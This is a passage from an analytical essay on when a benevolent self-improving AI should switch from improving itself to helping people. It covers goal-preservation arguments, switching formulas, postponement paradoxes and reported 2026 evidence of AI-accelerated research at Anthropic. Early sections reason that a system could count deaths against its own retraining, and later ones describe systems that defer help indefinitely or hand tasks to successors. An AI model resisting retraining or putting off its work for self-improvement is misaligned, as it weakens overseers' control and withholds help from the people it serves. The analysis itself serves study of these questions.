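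A critic in the same discussion answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is refusing a necessary means to it. The paper's reply is that this means is the goal itself, and means-rationality does not forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have.

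The critic has the better argument if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to be blue on Tuesday, whatever one wants by then. Another participant says that an agent can score future states by its present goal or by whatever goal it will have at the time. An agent that uses its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, while one that uses its later goals would do best to give itself very easy ones immediately. Southan says that the paper relies on neither rule, but the formal models do use one. Tarsney's agents rank outcomes by a fixed utility function and are certain that it will not change, so his proofs cannot settle whether an agent would protect its goal during self-improvement.

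A goal of reducing deaths is naturally of the first kind. If retraining would make the disease system indifferent to patients, more people would die, and the system can count those deaths against retraining while it still cares about patients. Gallow's result on desire preservation supports the same conclusion, but only as a tendency. He describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, where pressing either button would make it want to press the other. This agent serves its present goal by letting the goal change.

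### When the agent's goal is benign

If we know that the disease system wants to reduce deaths, we can work out whether that goal favours self-improvement, so we learn very little about the system from the share of random goals that do. Random goals in Tarsney's sense are also a strange guide to benign ones, because they are as likely to rank all the patients dying above all of them recovering as the reverse. Tarsney says he has given no reason to regard the goals of real AI agents as random. For all he has shown, their values may predictably make them disinclined to seek power, or make any power they acquire harmless.

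Some of the results don't depend on random goals, however, and these do apply to a benign agent. If an expected-utility maximiser gains options without giving anything up, it can ignore the new ones, so it is never worse off by its own standard. Theorems 2 and 3 apply to any utility function that meets their conditions, and a benign utility function can meet them. In the Bit Universe, the people in the second region lost their bits to an agent that gave them a weight of 0.4. It would have left them alone if it had given them 0.6. A benign agent might well give people's present circumstances enough weight, but calling its goal benign doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to check.

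Knowing that a goal is benign may even strengthen the case that capability is useful. Saving 900 patients is better than saving 800 and worse than saving 1,000, so the goal resembles the dial with a target, where a longer reach usually helps. It is less clear which capability helps, because two health authorities with benign goals could choose different improvements, as in Tarsney's four-outcome example. One that mainly fears a single terrible epidemic would want a system that can rule out a bad outcome, while one that hopes for a single great cure would want a system that can make a good outcome more likely.

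In another of Gallow's examples, Sia's goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This benign goal counts against improving first, because enhancing her own cognition would only keep the person waiting. In the ten-year disease programme with secure funding, by contrast, a year of retraining saves more people than are lost to the delay. The two cases differ in how long the work lasts and how much harm each day of waiting does, and a theorem about goals in general does not take either into account.

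## When to stop improving and start helping

In simple cases, a short calculation gives the date when a system should stop improving and start helping. The inputs are the growth rate g, the length of the work and, if the system discounts, the discount rate r.

The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. First, while the system puts all its effort into improvement, its capability grows at a constant rate g, so after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting level. Second, the help it gives is proportional to its capability and to the share of its effort that goes into helping. Third, the system doesn't improve by helping, which is often false because many systems get better by doing the work. The growth rates are invented for illustration. Capability that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.693, and g = 0.2 means growth of about 22% a year.

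### One job to finish

Some jobs, such as finding a cure, are worth nothing until they are complete. Suppose such a job would take N years at the system's present ability. If the system first spends s years improving at rate g, the job then takes N × e^(−gs) years, and the total time is s + N × e^(−gs).

One more day of improvement delays the start of the work by a day and shortens the work by g days for each year it would still take. The extra day therefore saves time overall only if the job would still take longer than 1/g years. The system should improve until the job would take 1/g years, which happens after (1/g) × ln(gN) years, and then do it. If N is less than 1/g to begin with, the system should start work immediately.

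With yearly doubling, 1/g is 1.44 years. A one-year job should start at once, since improving for a year first would cut the work to six months but bring the total to eighteen. The system finishes a ten-year job soonest by improving for 2.8 years and then working for 1.4, a total of 4.2 years. A hundred-year job would take a total of 7.6 years, with the extra 3.3 years all spent on improvement.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, examines when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer and start a long calculation. It takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a calculation that would take less than about 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts now. If the calculation would take 40 months,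 a researcher could wait two years, buy a new computer and finish at about the same time as a colleague who started straight away.

If the job would take 41.2 months now, the researcher's best plan is to wait 12 months and then compute for 26, which saves 3.25 months. That is only 8% of the total, so waiting hardly matters for a job a little over the threshold. But for the ten-year job with yearly doubling, improving first saves more than half the time.

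The astronomers' joke had a practical side. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites the 26-month rule, describes a parallel computer built for one research project and reports that processor speeds quadrupled shortly after it was completed. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

An astronomer who waits for a faster computer can do something else in the meantime, because the chip industry makes the improvements. A self-improving system has to make them itself, so it can't do the job at the same time. The same formula applies in both cases. If the system splits its time between improving and working, the improving should come first, because an improvement speeds up only the work done after it.

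Space travel raises the same problem over a longer timescale. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves today may be overtaken by a later one, so every crew has a reason to stay at home. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an "incentive trap". In a later summary, Kennedy (2013) pointed out that a crew gives up further progress when it departs, because its technology stays fixed from then on. But Kennedy's "wait calculation" shows that with steady growth, one departure date is best, and waiting beyond it is a mistake.

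Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's figures for a journey of six light years. With growth of about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the trip would then take 145 years. That travel time equals 1/g if speed grows by 0.7% a year, half the rate Kennedy gives. This would make sense if the 1.4% refers to available energy, because doubling a ship's speed at such speeds takes four times the energy. By the same formula, a ship that left today would take about 11,600 years.

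Kennedy thought it irrational to keep waiting for a breakthrough. In his paper's closing paragraph, quoted by Centauri Dreams, he argued that growth is the sum of many related sectors and that a discovery in one is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. He also noted that leaving earlier may turn out better if growth rates change. Shorter trips make waiting harder to justify. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers light-driven sails that could reach Alpha Centauri 20 years after launch. By the 1/g rule, postponing that launch would lead to an earlier arrival only if speeds were growing by more than about 5% a year.

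### A stream of help with an end date

Most help arrives gradually rather than all at once when a project is completed. The disease system saves 1,000 people a year at its present ability, and each of them benefits even if the programme never finishes anything. If the system spends the first s years of a T-year programme improving itself and the rest treating people, it saves 1,000 × e^(gs) × (T − s) people.

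Here an extra day of improvement means one less day of treatment, but it makes all later treatment slightly more effective. The gain exceeds the loss as long as g times the years remaining is more than 1. So the system should improve itself until 1/g years are left and then only treat patients. If the whole programme is shorter than 1/g years, it should treat patients from the first day.

With g = 0.2, 1/g is five years. In a ten-year programme, the system would improve for five years and treat patients for five, saving about 13,600 people instead of 10,000. With yearly doubling, it would improve for nearly 8.6 years and then save over half a million people in the remaining 17 months. The half-million figure results mainly from assuming eight and a half years of uninterrupted doubling.

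Uncomfortably, the rule makes the length of the helping phase depend on g and not on T. If the programme ran for twenty years instead of ten, all ten extra years would go into improvement, and the first patient would wait fifteen years for help.

The exact date matters less than it seems from the formula. With g = 0.2, a system that switched after three years instead of five would still save about 12,800 people. An authority that wanted treatment to begin two years sooner would give up 6% of the total. Waiting too long can save fewer people than never improving at all, because a system that switched after eight years would save 9,900.

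A wrong estimate of g can do similar damage. Suppose the system expects its capability to double every year, but the true value of g is 0.2. If it improves itself for 8.6 years as planned, it saves about 8,000 people, 2,000 fewer than if it had treated patients throughout. If it measured its own progress, it would notice the error early and could still switch at the right time, after five years, unless it kept expecting faster growth the next year.

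A programme that people keep renewing is even more dangerous. Suppose the authority extends the ten-year programme by a year every year, so that ten years always remain. Each year, the system with g = 0.2 plans to start treating patients in five years. It never starts, because the time left never falls to five years, even though the system applies the formula correctly every time.

If the system discounts later lives, it switches to helping sooner, because the later gains from an extra day's improvement count for less. With a discount rate r lower than g, the same reasoning as before gives a helping phase of (1/r) × ln(g/(g − r)) years. At g = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the helping phase lasts 5.75 years instead of five, so the first treatment comes only nine months earlier.

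The effect becomes large when r approaches g. In the earlier example of a programme with a 15% chance each year of permanently losing its funding, the risk works like a discount rate of about 0.16 if it is spread evenly over the year. At g = 0.2, the formula gives a helping phase of 10.3 years. The programme lasts only ten years, so the system should treat patients from the beginning. When r is at least g, it should do so however long the programme lasts.

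### When improvement slows down

Assuming steady growth is optimistic, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If g falls as the system improves, the same test for one more day applies, with the current value of g. Without discounting, the system should stop improving and start helping when g has fallen to 1 divided by the years remaining.

Suppose growth starts at a rate that would double capability in a year, and the rate halves with each year of improvement. In the ten-year programme, the system would then improve for 2.4 years instead of 8.6. It would reach a little over twice its original capability and save about 17,100 people, more than half a million fewer than if growth had not slowed.

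With a very long horizon and a positive discount rate r, the system should switch from improving to helping when g has fallen to r. A permanent stream of one life a year has a present value of 1/r lives, so a day of improvement is worthwhile as long as g/r is greater than 1.

In the same example, with r = 5%, the best time to switch is after 3.8 years, when the system has about two and a half times its original capability. Switching then has a present value of about 41,800 lives, compared with 20,000 if the system treats patients from the start. Switching after two years would give 38,300, which is most of the advantage, because the early improvements add the most. At r = 10%, the best time to switch is exactly a year earlier.

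These examples assume the system knows g. But a temporary slowdown looks the same as a permanent one while it is happening, so a system that hopes for a recovery can always find a reason to keep improving itself. Kennedy's argument against waiting for a breakthrough applies here too, because the system should base its decision on the growth it has grounds to expect.

### Doing both at once

So far the system has always put all its effort into either improvement or helping. This follows from assuming that the two-thousandth life saved in a year counts as much as the first, and that the last hour of effort each day saves as many people as the first. Under those assumptions, the same use of time is best for every hour of the day, so the system has no reason to mix the two.

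The answer changes if each further unit of help is worth less than the one before. In 1928, Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving raises the nation's later income but leaves people with less today, and a pound matters more to someone who has little than to someone who has plenty. A benevolent AI deciding when to improve itself and when to help faces the same problem, with effort in place of income and self-improvement in place of saving.

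A logarithm is a common way to represent the declining value of additional help. Doubling the amount of help then adds the same value whether people start with a little help or a lot. The logarithm also makes giving no help infinitely bad, which rules out a phase of pure improvement.

If the system puts a constant share u of its effort into helping, its capability grows at the rate g(1 − u). With no time horizon and a discount rate r, the total value of the plan, apart from a constant, is (ln u)/r + g(1 − u)/r². When r is below g, this is greatest at u = r/g, so the system should help from the first day, but with only that share of its effort. At g = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the share is 25%. If full-time improvement would double capability every year, the share falls to about 7% at the same discount rate.

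An investor with logarithmic value spends the fraction r of her wealth each year, which people often remember as just "spend the fraction r". A system's effort corresponds to her income, not her wealth, because effort is what the system divides between the present and the future. If r is 5% and her wealth earns 20%, she spends 5% of her wealth, which is a quarter of her income.

A logarithmic system is less extreme than one that helps nobody for years, but it still favours the future heavily. With g = 0.2, it saves 250 people a year at first, and this rate grows by about 16% a year. It takes more than nine years to reach the 1,000 a year it could have saved from the start.

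The logarithm is probably the wrong way to count lives if each life matters equally, because the two-thousandth patient has as much to lose as the first. It suits income or comfort better, where a small amount of help makes the most difference to people who have had none.

A second reason to mix helping with improving holds even when all lives count the same. The system can treat the most urgent and most curable patients first, as a clinic does when it can't treat everyone, so the first tenth of its effort may save far more than a tenth of the people. The last tenth may go to patients who would have recovered anyway. Improvement can also have diminishing returns, for instance if the system has to wait for experimental results however much effort it puts in. A sensible plan would then use some effort for urgent cases throughout and put the rest into improvement.

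### No last day

In the remaining case, growth is steady, value is linear and there is no time horizon. By the one-more-day test, waiting is then always better, because the gains over an endless future outweigh the loss from any finite delay. For every start date, there is a later one that is better. A system that always chose the better option would therefore never help anybody, which is the worst possible result.

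Discounting prevents endless postponement only if the discount rate r is at least as high as the growth rate g. The present value of starting after s years is proportional to e^((g − r)s), which keeps rising with s when g is larger than r. At g = 0.2 and an ordinary discount rate of r = 0.05, each further year of waiting makes the plan about 16% more valuable, so the system can still postpone its help forever.

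In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock imagined an "EverBetter Wine". Normal wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces the passage in which Pollock asks when one should drink it. The wine will always be better tomorrow, so someone who keeps waiting for it to improve never opens the bottle, and would have done better to drink a cheap wine tonight.

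*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a version that is closer to an AI improving itself first, because waiting does harm. A man in Purgatory can spend tomorrow in Hell and earn two days in Heaven. Each evening, as he leaves Hell, he gets the same offer again, and the days in Heaven he has earned are saved for later. Every offer looks good, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

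According to Arntzenius and colleagues, his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The disease system would make the same mistake if it compared "treat patients now" with "improve for one more year and then treat patients". If it will reason the same way next year, it will postpone treatment again, so choosing the second plan means choosing endless improvement.

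Noticing this isn't enough to give the system a stable plan. If it expects to wait forever, it should help now, because that is better than never helping. But if it expects to start helping next year, it does better to wait until then. Either expectation gives it a reason to act in a way that undermines that expectation.

The choice is difficult partly because no start date is best. One can only rank the options, as Arntzenius and colleagues say of a person who may choose any finite lifespan. Starting in ten years is better than starting in five, and both are much better than never. If the possible value has a ceiling, a late date comes close to it, but otherwise the choice needs an arbitrary threshold. The health authority could, for example, tell the system to begin when it can save 5,000 people a year, which takes about eight years at g = 0.2. People would have to choose that threshold,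 because the arithmetic can't justify 5,000 over 10,000.

Pollock's later *Against Optimality* drops the demand for a best plan for a different reason. It argues that a realistic agent can almost always improve a plan by adding steps towards some unrelated goal. A robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices can make either plan better than the other by adding a battery recharge. An agent that refused every plan with a better rival would therefore never adopt any. Pollock proposes judging a new plan by whether it improves the agent's whole collection of plans.

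That standard works for the robot example but not for the wine example. The disease system would improve its collection of plans by replacing "treat patients in five years" with "treat patients in six", and would improve it again by delaying further. An agent that can always revise its plan in this way needs something to make it stop.

A binding commitment would do that. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate it with Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She can safely eat any finite number, but she must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the rest. She does well if she can irrevocably commit to a million pieces and no more. A plan she can revoke doesn't help, because after the millionth piece she has the same reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people who can't bind themselves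 may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Philosophers disagree about whether the theory that leads Eve out of the Garden is excused just because it ruins only agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this doesn't shield a decision rule from criticism. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* finds that agents in such cases can be exploited even though their preferences have no obvious defect. It describes a general pattern in which each choice in an endless sequence looks right, but making all of them turns out far worse than the sequence seemed to promise.

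The designers of an AI system don't have to settle that dispute, because they can set a date for the system to start helping whether or not a rational agent would need one. But a date that even the people responsible for the system couldn't change would create a new problem, so it should bind the system while leaving those people free to move it earlier.

Eve's commitment also has to be extremely reliable. A footnote in the paper by Arntzenius and colleagues explains that if she has even a tiny independent chance of taking each later piece, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. With waiting, lapses are beneficial. A system with a 0.1% chance each day of starting to help would almost certainly start eventually, after 1,000 days on average, and would save more people than one that never lapsed.

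Real growth will not continue forever, which removes the extreme case but not every version of the problem. The system whose growth rate halves each year can never exceed about 2.7 times its original capability, and after seven years it has less than 1% left to gain. With a positive discount rate, it would have switched to helping long before then. Without discounting or a horizon, the remaining gain still outweighs any finite delay, because it would improve every year of an endless future.

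Ramsey faced a related difficulty because he thought it wrong to count later enjoyment for less merely because it is later. He assumed enjoyment has a highest attainable level and asked the nation to keep its total shortfall from that level as small as possible. Each year of hardship adds to the shortfall and so counts against waiting. The method works only if the nation can approach the highest level quickly enough for the total shortfall to be finite.

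Another possible answer is to prefer earlier benefits. Saad (2023), in *The Sooner the Better*, argues that, other things equal, people should prefer good events to happen earlier. The argument rests partly on a theory that the past and present exist but the future does not yet. A weak preference for earlier benefits can break ties, but it can't settle the case of EverBetter Wine, where the later bottle is better. To settle that case, the preference would have to be strong enough to offset the wine's improvement.

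### Leaving the job to a successor

A system can also put off its task for no benefit because it is confident that a later version of itself will do it. The procrastination paradox shows how this could happen to an agent that acts only on what it can prove.

Imagine an endless line of agents, each the successor of the one before. Every agent can press a button, and all that matters is that some agent eventually does. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later one will. The first agent then reasons as follows.

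1. My successor will follow the same rule as I do.
2. So it will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
3. Whatever my successor proves is true.
4. In both cases somebody after me presses the button, so I don't need to.

Every later agent reasons the same way and leaves the action to the next, so nobody acts. The argument never establishes that any of them would. In the disease case, each version of the system would leave the patients to the next version, sincerely believing that treatment was certain to come.

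The mistake is the trust in the third step. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories. Each theory includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and proves that everything the next theory proves is true. According to the theorem, these theories have only nonstandard models, meaning they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can assert that somebody presses the button at step n, where n is one of the extra numbers, so no agent ever reaches that step.

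Without that trust, an agent would never improve itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that in one logical model, naive approaches fail in one of two ways. An agent with too much trust in its own reasoning can put off an important task forever, while one with too little can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. The paper calls the second failure the "Löbian obstacle", after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own proofs are always right, so an agent that relies on it can't vouch for a successor that reasons in the same way.

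*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two restrictions that avoid the need for general trust. One forbids the successor to act, so that it only proves theorems for the original agent. The other limits which parts of its own source code the agent may rewrite. Both give up some of the benefit of improvement. Under the first, for example, the original system must still treat patients itself, however capable its successor is.

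Limiting the number of handovers also works. If the agents can hand the task on only ten times, the last agent has no successor to rely on and must press the button. The others can correctly prove that it will, so they leave the job to it. The limit therefore guarantees that help arrives, but only at the last possible moment. Here Saad's weak preference for earlier benefits is enough to prevent the delay. Waiting gains nothing, so the first agent presses the button immediately.

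In a discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant doubts that endless deferral could happen in real life. The reply is that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button now, even in the infinite case. A formal theory that misses this therefore hasn't captured human reasoning, and it gives us less reason to trust an AI's reasoning. This is a fair criticism of the theory but weak evidence about present AI systems, which don't decide what to do by proving theorems about their successors. A more immediate danger for them would be a policy of always leaving the work to the next model, which they could follow simply because the next model always looked better.

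### Conditions and verdicts

The verdicts in the table assume that the responsible people have authorised the improvement and that the system's goal survives it.

| Conditions | When to start helping | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| One job that would take N years now | At once if N is below 1/g; otherwise after (1/g) × ln(gN) years | Yearly doubling: at once for a one-year job, after 2.8 years for a ten-year job |
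| Steady growth, help counts until T, no discounting | When 1/g years remain, or at once if T is shorter than that | g = 0.2, T = 10: after 5 years |
| The same with a discount rate r below g | When (1/r) × ln(g/(g − r)) years remain, or at once if T is shorter than that | g = 0.2, r = 0.05, T = 10: after 4.25 years |
| Discount rate at or above g | At once | g = 0.2, r = 0.25 |
| Slowing growth, very long horizon, discounting | When g has fallen to r | g halves yearly from 0.693, r = 0.05: after 3.8 years |
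| Logarithmic value, steady growth, no horizon, r below g | At once, with the share r/g of all effort | g = 0.2, r = 0.05: 25% helping, 75% improving |
| Linear value, steady growth above r, no horizon | No best date; someone has to set one | EverBetter Wine |

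## How much self-improvement returns

The switching rule depends on the growth rate g, and the examples so far used invented values for it. Nobody has measured g for a system that chooses to improve itself. AI companies have related evidence because they now use their systems to help develop better ones. People direct that work, so it is evidence about the return on effort, not about whether a system would choose to improve itself.

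### Why a loop speeds up or fades

When an AI system helps with AI research, a better system does better research, which produces a better system. But later discoveries are usually harder, so progress accelerates only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Suppose a system takes a year to double its capability, and each doubling makes it twice as fast at research. If the second doubling needs three times as much research as the first, it will take a year and a half. With the same ratio each time, the first four doublings will take about eight years. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second will take nine months and the first four about two years and nine months. If each needs exactly twice as much, the system keeps doubling once a year. Most of the earlier calculations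 assumed this steady growth, which requires the research needed for each doubling to grow exactly as fast as the system's research speed.

Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because discoveries could become harder too quickly. The paper measures this with the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. Research effort combines human researchers, computing for experiments and AI systems that do research. The paper takes both to be roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1. In the example above, the return is 1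 in the steady case, about 0.6 in the slower case and about 1.7 in the faster case.

That example assumed that research speed rises in proportion to capability. In practice, people and experiments still limit the research, so the calculation needs two more quantities. The first is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The second is how much each extra point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without additional people or computing if each point added at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025.

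The 9% comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the company's coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and a 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is a fourfold increase.

The table applies these values to a developer that stops adding researchers and computing power. It assumes that progress is proportional to research effort and that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

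| Research effort added by each ECI point | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | Efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Twice as long | 4.3 times the starting level |
| 9% | About a third longer | 7.7 times |
| Break-even, about 15% | The same | 27 times |
| 20% | 12% shorter | About 160 times |

At 9%, AI's help nearly doubles what the developer achieves in three years, but progress still slows. The disease system's progress would also slow if the health authority gave it a fixed number of processors. AI companies have been adding people and chips every year, so their past progress probably suggests a higher g than such a system would achieve.

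The 9% estimate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more than earlier ones. In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

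The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for a system that improves without human help.

### Where progress can stall

Even if the loop is strong enough to accelerate, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the computing power that process needs by a factor of a thousand would reduce the total by only about half. Some algorithms are also close to a limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could also end the acceleration.

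AI could also get better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. A system can test within hours whether a change makes a program faster, but a drug trial can take years. The disease system might therefore improve its own code quickly and still have little new to offer patients.

The recent speed of progress doesn't show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to make progress self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

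### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the real figure is a bit lower.

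Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. In one simple case, researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work. They could then produce at most twice as much code, however fast coding became. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI also sped up the other work, that the other work limited output less strictly than assumed, or that much of the extra code was worth less.

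Anthropic also compared its models' judgement with that of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is more relevant than the amount of code, because researchers who can write code almost instantly still have to choose what to try.

In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it carries it out from beginning to end under human supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work.

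These figures come from Anthropic itself, and the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of the projects and finished each one when a person would have, the index would rise though the work went no faster. The critic Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, thought the June figures showed only faster coding, "entirely under human control". Evidence from outside the company now suggests that the models themselves are improving faster, though still under people's direction.

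### An outside estimate

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they improved 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

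METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI but considers that estimate very uncertain. AI mostly assisted human researchers, although METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

Earlier estimates were lower. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, so the rise from 1.7 doesn't show that progress sped up between the two estimates.

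METR's estimate is stronger evidence than Anthropic's surveys, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

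Anthropic's safety policy also uses a twofold acceleration as its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In a filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true. The announcement is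 partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement.

### How much research a twofold pace takes

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

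Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, improving algorithms three times as fast with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. At the lower end of Cotra's range, it takes four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour now has to increase about tenfold.

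In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times. Cotra notes that this is close to ten, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on labour and experiments being equally important.

The pace may not stay at twice the old rate either. The human workforce is growing at about the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

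According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff polled about a newer model reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At Cunningham and colleagues' break-even figure of 15% per ECI point, research effort doubles in about five points. So even if the polls were right and research effort doubled along with productivity, the loop would be strong enough only if the newer model scored no more than about five points above Mythos 5.

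### From faster research to more help

The switching rule depends on how fast the help a system can give grows, and no index of benchmark scores measures that directly. In the disease case, help is measured in patients saved per year, and a five-point gain on the ECI could mean thousands more patients saved or no change.

A May survey of technical workers by METR (2026) comes a little closer. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and they put the figure at 2 for March 2026. By these estimates, the total value of their work rose 54%, or g = 0.43. But the part that AI added more than tripled, from 0.3 to 1, which gives a g of about 1.2. If either rate were steady, a system that didn't discount would switch to helping with two years and four months left at g = 0.43, or ten months left at g = 1.2.

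Both values of g are probably too high for a single system with fixed resources, because they reflect the spending of a whole industry. They also depend on the workers' own estimates. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

The benefits can also take years to reach other people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If the disease system's improvements spread through hospitals that slowly, a short programme could end before many patients benefited.

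AI developers divide their computing power between research and serving users, so they have to choose between improving their systems and helping people with them. Published figures cover only part of this split. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2024, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The estimate excludes computing used to serve customers, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and service.

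OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Some of that computing could presumably have served customers instead.

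Developers can also slow down improvement while continuing to serve users. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also won't use any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable during the 14 days after training it. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so customers had new models to use during the delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check when the training was originally due to start.

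## The risk that the improved system loses the goal

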